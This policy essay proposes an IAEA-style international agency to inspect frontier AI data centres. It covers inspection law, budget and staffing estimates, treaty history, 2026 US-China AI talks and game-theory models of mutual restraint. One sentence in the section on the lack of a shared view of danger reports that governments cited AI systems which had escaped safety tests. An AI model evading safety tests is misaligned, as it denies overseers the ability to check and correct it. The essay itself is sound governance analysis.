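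The United States passed a law on inspections of chemical plants in 1998. Officials must first ask for the owner's consent. If the owner refuses a routine inspection, they need an administrative warrant from a judge, which does not require evidence that the owner has probably committed a crime. If the owner refuses a challenge inspection, they need a criminal search warrant, which requires evidence of probable wrongdoing, and a foreign government's suspicion might not be enough to get one. A company can also sue the US government if an inspector causes it loss by revealing its trade secrets.

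A government could make entry easier for inspectors by requiring every operator of a large data centre to accept inspections as a condition of its licence. This would settle consent before any dispute arose. But the building's owner, the cloud company that runs the chips and the developer that rents them are often separate firms. The law would have to bind all of them, or inspectors might get into the building without any right to see what the chips were doing.

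Companies could also sign an agreement of their own. Intelsat, an international organisation founded in 1964 to run communications satellites, eventually had two founding agreements. Governments signed the main one. The second covered finance and operations, and a government could either sign it or have a telephone company do so. Comsat, a private company, signed it for the United States. AI developers could similarly sign a technical agreement on logs, equipment and the protection of secrets, but they should not get a vote on whether one of them had broken the rules.

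### What the IAEA costs and who pays

The IAEA's regular budget for 2026 is €442.1 million, the same as for 2025, according to *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (IAEA, 2025). Nuclear verification gets €171.4 million of it. The agency carries out a little over 3,000 inspections and other field activities a year, so each costs about €57,000, including the laboratories, cameras and analysts that support it.

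The IAEA Secretariat asked for 3.8 per cent more for 2026 to cover higher prices, but members refused. In May, the G-77 (2026), a group of developing countries, complained that members planned no increase for 2027 either. If costs rise by 3.8 per cent in both years, the 2027 budget will buy about 7 per cent less than the 2025 one. The G-77 also wants the agency to divide its money evenly between promotion, safety and safeguards. Developing countries would probably demand something similar of an AI agency, and be more willing to pay for inspectors if it also paid for access and training.

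The IAEA sets members' dues using the UN's scale, which takes account of national income, population and debt, and adjusts them for its own membership. The United States and China together owe 45 per cent of the dues and have increasingly paid late, according to *Funding crisis leaves UN nuclear watchdog begging for resources* (2026), an opinion piece in The Korea Times. In May 2026 members still owed €124.2 million in regular dues, an increase that the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 2* (2026) called unprecedented. The next month, the Director General told the Board that the agency could cover its operations only until mid-August. More than half the members had not paid for the year, according to the European Union's *Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026).

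The chemical weapons inspectorate is also short of money. In November 2026 it was missing a quarter of its €83 million budget, according to *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026). An expert quoted in The Times of Israel's *Missing US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* said the United States had paid only a fifth of its €17 million share by October. The unpaid €13.6 million would be about two-thirds of the gap. The agency had used up its €8 million reserve and planned to pause operations in December, which could delay the destruction of chemical weapons recently found in Syria.

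An AI agency would be even more exposed to late payment than the IAEA, because its two largest payers would also be the two countries with the most to inspect. Either could weaken the inspectorate by paying late, without openly breaking the agreement. An IAEA member can lose its vote only once it is more than two years behind on its contributions. That is far too slow for AI, where a forbidden training run might take a month.

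### A rough budget for AI inspectors

Nobody has run an AI inspectorate, so its cost depends on guesses. Epoch AI counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips. If sites held 50,000 chips on average, there would be about 400 of them. Suppose that four inspectors visit each site four times a year for five days:

**400 sites × 4 visits × 4 people × 5 days = 32,000 working days**

If each inspector spent 100 days a year on site, the agency would need 320 inspectors. The estimate below adds 130 support staff and 350 specialists. It prices ordinary staff at €214,000 each, which is the IAEA's verification budget divided by the 800 inspectors that The Korea Times reports. The 800 figure probably includes other safeguards staff.

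| Item | Assumption | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors and support staff | 450 people at €214,000 | €96 million |
| Engineers, analysts and model testers | 350 people at €500,000 | €175 million |
| Monitoring equipment | €1 million per site, replaced every five years | €80 million |
| Chips for repeating parts of training runs | 1 per cent of 50 runs of 10^26 FLOP, or 3,950 H100s at €12,000 each | €47 million |
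| **Total** | | **€398 million** |

This is more than twice what the IAEA spends on verification, but less than its whole regular budget. The number of sites affects the cost most. If a lower threshold brought in 4,000 sites and inspectors visited each just as often, the total would rise to about €1.7 billion. The agency would then have to choose most of its visits at random.

A fee on chips could replace some of the national dues. At €20 a year for each of the 20.2 million chips, it would raise about €400 million. Owners would hardly notice the fee because it is such a small fraction of a chip's price. If manufacturers collected four years' fees at the time of sale, no government could hold back the money later. But governments would first have to pass laws to impose the fee, and the agency would have a financial interest in chip sales.

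### Hiring people who could work for the companies

An experienced specialist at a UN agency earns very roughly $100,000 to $170,000 a year, usually free of income tax. Frontier AI companies pay many researchers several times that, partly in shares. The €500,000 in the estimate is meant to narrow the gap, and the agency would need its own pay scale to offer it. The agency would need AI researchers mainly to test models and recognise new ways to cheat. Most of the staff would not need such rare skills. For example, an electrical engineer can check power meters, and an accountant can track chip sales.

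Borrowed staff would be cheaper. The IAEA already uses "cost-free experts" whose governments pay them, and its Statute requires it to keep its permanent staff to a minimum. National AI safety institutes could lend testers for a year or two and get them back with more experience.

Staff on loan may remain loyal to the government that pays them. The UN commission that disarmed Iraq in the 1990s relied heavily on borrowed experts. In 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the commission's work to eavesdrop on Iraq's government, which gave Iraq a strong argument against letting inspectors return. The commission's successor employed its inspectors directly. An AI agency could use borrowed staff to develop tests and write standards, but send only its own employees into data centres.

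People from industry bring a different conflict of interest. An inspector who owns shares in a company, or hopes to work there next year, has a reason to overlook its problems. The agency could require new staff to sell such shares, bar them from inspecting a former employer for three years, and pay them for a year after they leave if they don't work for companies they inspected. Each site team could include people of several nationalities. Stricter rules will mean fewer experts apply, so it would be sensible to apply the strictest ones only to staff who inspect or test.

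Industry funding does not have to give companies control. Hassabis wants AI companies to provide most of the funding for his standards body. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers nearly all of its budget through fees on the companies it regulates, which cannot withhold the fees or pick another regulator. By contrast, before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that sold mortgage securities paid for the ratings and could choose which credit-rating agency to hire, so a strict agency risked losing business.

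An AI agency could take company money through a compulsory fee set by a published formula, while member governments decide its budget. Voluntary gifts need tighter rules because they can let donors choose which projects go ahead. The IAEA's plans for 2026 include €159.4 million of operational work that its regular budget does not cover and that depends on donors. If AI companies had the same choice, a company might fund crop forecasting but not tests of its own models.

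## Whether governments would agree to create it

Governments took more than 40 years to give the IAEA its present powers. They agreed to each increase only after something changed their view of the danger or of their own interests.

### How the IAEA gained its powers

The United States at first tried to keep nuclear technology to itself. That policy had failed by the time Eisenhower proposed an international atomic energy agency in December 1953, since the Soviet Union and Britain both had the bomb. The United States could not stop the technology from spreading, but it could supply it on its own conditions and win allies and customers. The Soviet government initially refused to discuss an agency unless governments also renounced the use of nuclear weapons, but it dropped the condition once it saw that the United States would go ahead anyway.

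Governments could accept the IAEA's 1956 Statute partly because it committed them to little. Even so, India complained that inspections would fall only on countries that needed foreign help, and the Soviet Union supported India. In 1961 the Board adopted the first safeguards rules, which covered only reactors that produced less than 100 megawatts of heat and so excluded nearly every commercial power station.

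France tested a bomb in 1960 and China in 1964. Between those tests, the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war. Both came to think they would be worse off in a world with many nuclear powers, and Moscow particularly feared a West German bomb. The Soviet Union began to support IAEA safeguards in 1963, and in August 1967 the two rivals presented identical drafts of a non-proliferation treaty. West Germany and Japan worried that inspections would burden their industries while American plants were exempt, so the United States and Britain offered to open their own civil plants too. The treaty took effect in 1970. The Additional Protocol followed in 1997, after Iraq's secret programme exposed a specific gap in the rules.

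The United States and the Soviet Union gave up very little in these steps, because the inspections fell mainly on other countries. They did not agree to let each other inspect their nuclear missiles until a 1987 treaty, more than 40 years after Hiroshima. For AI, the closest equivalent to the Non-Proliferation Treaty would be a deal in which the United States and China kept their frontier developers and together stopped everyone else from having them. That would be the easiest treaty for them to sign. An agency that inspected those two countries first would need a treaty more like the 1987 one.

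### Two agreements that stalled

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors, and in 1995 its members began to negotiate a protocol that would add some. By the spring of 2001 they had a draft of about 200 pages. Under it, countries would declare their biodefence programmes and certain other laboratories, a new agency would visit some of these at random, and any member could request an investigation of a suspected breach. On 25 July 2001 the United States rejected the draft and said that no amendments could make it acceptable, and the talks collapsed.

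American officials argued that a laboratory for germ weapons can look just like one for vaccines, so the visits would rarely catch cheating but might expose biodefence work and companies' trade secrets. Supporters thought the visits would at least make cheating riskier. Six weeks later, *The New York Times* revealed that the United States had been running secret biodefence projects, one of which had built a small germ factory from commercial equipment. The objections may have been sincere, but the government also had these projects to hide.

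American officials could raise both objections against AI inspectors. The objection about detection is weaker for now, because a frontier training run, which needs thousands of chips, is harder to hide than a germ laboratory, which needs a few rooms. It will get stronger if better methods let developers do dangerous work with a few dozen chips.

Detection was a smaller problem for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, because an underground nuclear explosion shakes the ground far beyond a country's borders. The treaty provides for 321 stations to detect tremors, sound waves and radioactive particles in the air. Most of them are working, and the network detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests. But the treaty takes effect only when 44 named countries have ratified it. The US Senate voted it down by 51 to 48 in 1999, and Russia withdrew its ratification in November 2023,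 leaving nine of the 44 still to ratify. Until they do, the network can keep operating, but inspectors have no right to visit a suspected test site.

The IAEA's founders kept any single country from blocking the agency by requiring 18 ratifications for its Statute, including any three of the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and Canada. An AI treaty that required both the United States and China to ratify might never take effect, but if it required neither, it could take effect with about a tenth of the world's AI computing power under its authority. The AI agency's founders could let it open early to collect accident reports and develop tests, and have inspections begin only when both countries had joined.

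The US Constitution adds another obstacle, since a treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present, or 67 if all attend. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty got only 48 in 1999. A president can make a less formal agreement without the Senate, but the next president can easily leave it, as Donald Trump left the Iran nuclear agreement in 2018.

### Proposals from other governments and the UN

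In September 2026 Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, proposed that UN members work towards an institution for AI. It could set standards, help with verification and bring governments together when AI systems reach certain levels of ability. Støre compared it to the IAEA, according to the Turkish outlet Anews.

A joint statement that the Dutch government published on 22 September has Støre's name at the top and makes much the same proposal. Leaders and ministers from 21 countries signed it, including Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain and Singapore, along with the European Commission. They want AI companies to test models before release and give qualified outside experts enough access to judge the risks, and they want governments to share reports of serious incidents. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*,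 writes that the new body would "verify compliance", which is a bigger job than facilitating verification. But the signatories ask UN members only to consider creating the body.

The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign. The signatories have less than a tenth of the world's AI computing power, so an agency they created among themselves would have little to inspect. Even the Netherlands, home of ASML, would struggle to use its hold on chip-making against Washington. Britain may try a different route. According to Stanciuc, its prime minister, Andy Burnham, has said he wants to broker a global AI agreement when Britain chairs the G20.

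President Trump rejected binding global rules on AI at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) dates his remarks to 19 November. The US broadcaster VOA quotes him as saying that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation". He also called the technology "almost completely good" but said "we have to be careful". So he objects to who would make the rules and does not deny that there are risks. He might accept a narrow agreement with China on accidents, but he would not accept a worldwide regulator.

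The UN already has two bodies for AI, which the General Assembly set up in August 2025. The scientific panel has 40 members, who assess published research but are not allowed to tell governments what to do. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting of governments, companies and researchers, scheduled for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. Both deal only with non-military AI. Neither has inspectors, and the United States objected even to the panel's appointment. The panel could still help an agency by giving governments a common account of the evidence, one that does not come from the US or Chinese government.

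In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably with headquarters in Shanghai. The proposal focused on giving developing countries access to AI and coordinating standards, and it did not provide for inspectors. Asia Times (2026) reports that China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly developing ones, at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026. Such an organisation could compete with an inspectorate for members, since it would offer technology without requiring them to open their data centres to inspection.

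### What the United States and China have agreed

The US and Chinese governments first met on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November their presidents agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. In May 2026 Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to launch a dialogue between their governments on AI, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026) by CISS, a research centre at Tsinghua University. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was to lead the American side in talks planned for mid-September. Chen (2026), in *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*, called them the first official talks devoted only to AI since Trump's return to office.

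After Trump and Xi met in Washington, each government published its own account, and ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. According to both accounts, the two countries' dialogue on AI will cover risks and benefits, and they will set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House calls the subject "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese text uses the ordinary term. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) points out that neither side had made clear which incidents it would report or what it would tell the other. Before the summit, Trump had said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China did too, according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Xi, by contrast, spoke of keeping AI under human control.

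The November meetings added little that outsiders could examine. The Russian state outlet Sputnik reported in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) that Bessent told an American audience he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. When Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November, they promised greater cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*.

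The next day, Bessent said on television that the presidents had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). As quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), the agreement is that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". VOA notes that no written statement from the talks includes this. In the Chinese account, Xi called more generally for AI to remain under human control (Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026)). It would be hard to hold either side to an unwritten promise that only one side has described in detail.

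Three days before Trump and Xi met, the United States issued a new rule against foreign data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, according to GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate*. The two leaders expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

A hotline can come before a more substantial agreement. The United States and the Soviet Union set one up in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, and in August they signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. But Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that leaders' support will produce only "a channel rather than a process" unless both governments have agencies that can evaluate models and decide what counts as dangerous. The American testing centre is not yet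 a strong example of such an agency, having lost its director in July after three months.

### Whether restraint is rational

*A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both countries. Their sequel, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, adds that outsiders could verify and audit the limits. Whether restraint is rational for both countries depends on how each government values winning, losing and avoiding a catastrophe.

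A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how much. Count mutual restraint as 0, winning a race as +15, losing it as −10, and a catastrophe that ruins both countries as −100. Let p be the chance that racing ends in catastrophe, whether one country races or both do. If both race and neither is ahead, each has an even chance of winning, so a country can expect:

**Racing alone: 15(1 − p) − 100p**

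**Both racing: 2.5(1 − p) − 100p**

**Holding back alone: −10(1 − p) − 100p**

| Chance of catastrophe | Racing alone | Both racing | Holding back alone | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 13.9 | 1.5 | −10.9 | Both prefer a race to mutual restraint |
| 5% | 9.3 | −2.6 | −14.5 | Both prefer mutual restraint, but each would gain by cheating |
| 20% | −8 | −18 | −28 | Each prefers restraint if it expects the other to hold back |

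With a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe, Martin and Kelly's conclusion holds as long as each side trusts the other, because a country that holds back alone does worst. On these numbers, a government should hold back only if it thinks its rival is at least 56 per cent likely to do the same. Game theorists call this kind of situation a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a rabbit alone. Fortune (2026) describes the competition between the United States and China this way.

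If p is 5 per cent, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, but at 1 per cent they have nothing to negotiate about. A comment on the online essay *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* calls the second case a deadlock, which arises when the danger seems very low and the gain from winning exceeds the loss from losing. With the numbers above, the deadlock lasts until p reaches about 2.4 per cent, and the prisoner's dilemma runs from there to about 13 per cent. Two governments could therefore both reason soundly and still disagree about a treaty because they estimate p differently.

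The calculation also treats the two countries as equals. If the leader has an 80 per cent chance of winning, mutual racing at a 5 per cent risk is worth 4.5 to it and −9.8 to its rival. The leader then prefers to race unless it puts the risk above about 9 per cent. The country that is behind has a different objection, which is that restraint could freeze it in second place. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, thinks China will refuse any deal that would do so. He wants the United States to be ready to threaten "throttling" and to give that up in exchange for a mutual deal on the pace of AI. A treaty might have to let the slower country catch up to a common limit, which would require the leader to give up part of the advantage it was racing for.

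### Whether inspectors could change the answer

David Sacks, a senior AI adviser to Trump, rejects restraint because "we don't have trust and we can't verify", according to the Associated Press's *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). He is largely right about the present, since nobody has yet tested the proposed inspection systems against a hostile government. His conclusion would be weaker if inspectors could catch most cheating in time.

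The share of cheats that inspectors must catch also depends on the danger. Suppose a country that cheats and is caught early gains no head start, because its rival immediately starts racing too. If the risk of catastrophe is 3 per cent, inspectors must then catch at least 95 per cent of cheats to deter cheating. At a 5 per cent risk they must catch at least 78 per cent, and at 10 per cent only 31 per cent. Governments that worry less about AI therefore need much more reliable inspections before restraint makes sense for them.

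Two RAND models reach different results on whether rival countries would cooperate. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, starts from a single round of a prisoner's dilemma and finds that each country does best by sabotaging the other, although both would grow faster if they cooperated. RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* models repeated interaction, in which each country may comply, race openly or cheat in secret in each period. It finds that restraint can last if each country can detect and punish cheating. The second model seems closer to how governments deal with each other, but it finds that verification is less effective when both sides think artificial general intelligence is near, because too little time remains for punishment.

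In the repeated model, each government first decides how closely to supervise its own AI companies. A government that does not know what its companies are doing cannot prove to a rival that it is complying with a treaty. RAND therefore treats domestic chip registries, licences and audits as preparation for one. The United States has so far relied mostly on voluntary commitments, so it would struggle to prove its compliance.

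Another view is that the United States could slow down without a treaty. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods. If American developers slowed down, Chinese developers would have less to copy. If that is right, the United States would give up less by slowing down alone than the calculation above assumes, and it could start before China agreed to anything. But the estimate would be a weak basis for a long pause, since Chinese companies could respond by doing more research of their own.

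### No shared view of the danger

A critique in *Foreign Affairs* in September 2026 points out that AI has had no event like Hiroshima. Nuclear negotiators agreed on what the weapon did to a city, even if they disagreed about almost everything else. *US should not view AI devt through lens of 'hegemonic preservation'*, an opinion piece in the Chinese state-run Global Times, likewise argues that Cold War arms control needed a common interest in preventing annihilation. It suggests that the language of arms control could now be used to make the American lead permanent.

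The lack of an AI disaster only partly explains why governments have not agreed to create an agency. The plan for international ownership of atomic energy failed within a year and a half of the bombing of Hiroshima. The Cuban missile crisis destroyed no city, but it did more to bring the United States and the Soviet Union together, because both leaders believed they had nearly lost control. The AI incidents of 2026 have also encouraged cooperation somewhat. The 21 governments referred to systems that had escaped safety tests, and three weeks later about 400 scientists asked for an international body. In Washington, the same incidents have so far led mainly to voluntary measures.

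Governments can also agree on what to do about a danger without agreeing on how likely it is. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) proposes a pact with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. A government that thinks a warning sign will never appear gives up little by promising to stop if it does. The promise would be more reliable if the two sides agreed in advance on the test, the score that triggers a response, and the response itself, because each would otherwise be tempted to explain the result away.

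### First steps that need no treaty

The easiest step would be shared research on verification. In 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva set up a group of seismologists from East and West, who spent two decades practising the exchange of earthquake data. Much of the test-ban treaty's monitoring network grew out of their work. American and Chinese engineers could similarly try to break each other's designs for power sensors, network taps and tamper-proof seals, using old chips and no secret models. The engineers might learn something about how to attack real data centres, so both governments would want to choose the equipment carefully.

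Voluntary declarations would reveal more about actual data centres but would be easier to fake. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention agreed in 1986 to exchange yearly reports on their laboratories and unusual outbreaks of disease. For decades, most members submitted no report in a typical year, and the Soviet Union left out its secret weapons programme. Declarations of large computing sites would be useful mainly where someone could check them against chip sales or electricity use. To make a declaration, each government would also have to find out what sites it had, which RAND considers a condition for any later agreement.

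A pilot inspection would demand the most trust of the three, but it has a good precedent. A 1974 treaty limiting American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons went unratified for 16 years, partly because American officials doubted that they could measure Soviet explosions accurately. In August and September 1988, scientists from each country measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. The two governments agreed on new inspection rules in 1990, and the treaty took effect that December.

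For AI, each country could open one data centre for one training run of a model that its developer already planned to publish. A run of 10^24 FLOP on 1,000 H100s, or the equivalent in Chinese chips, would take about a month. Visiting engineers would try to confirm the declared job with sensors and by repeating parts of it, while the host ran some undeclared jobs to test whether they noticed. Norway could help to design the exercise because it has worked with Britain since 2007 on how inspectors could confirm the dismantling of a nuclear warhead without learning its design. If the visitors found 16 of 20 undeclared jobs, both governments would have a measured detection rate of 80 per cent to discuss.
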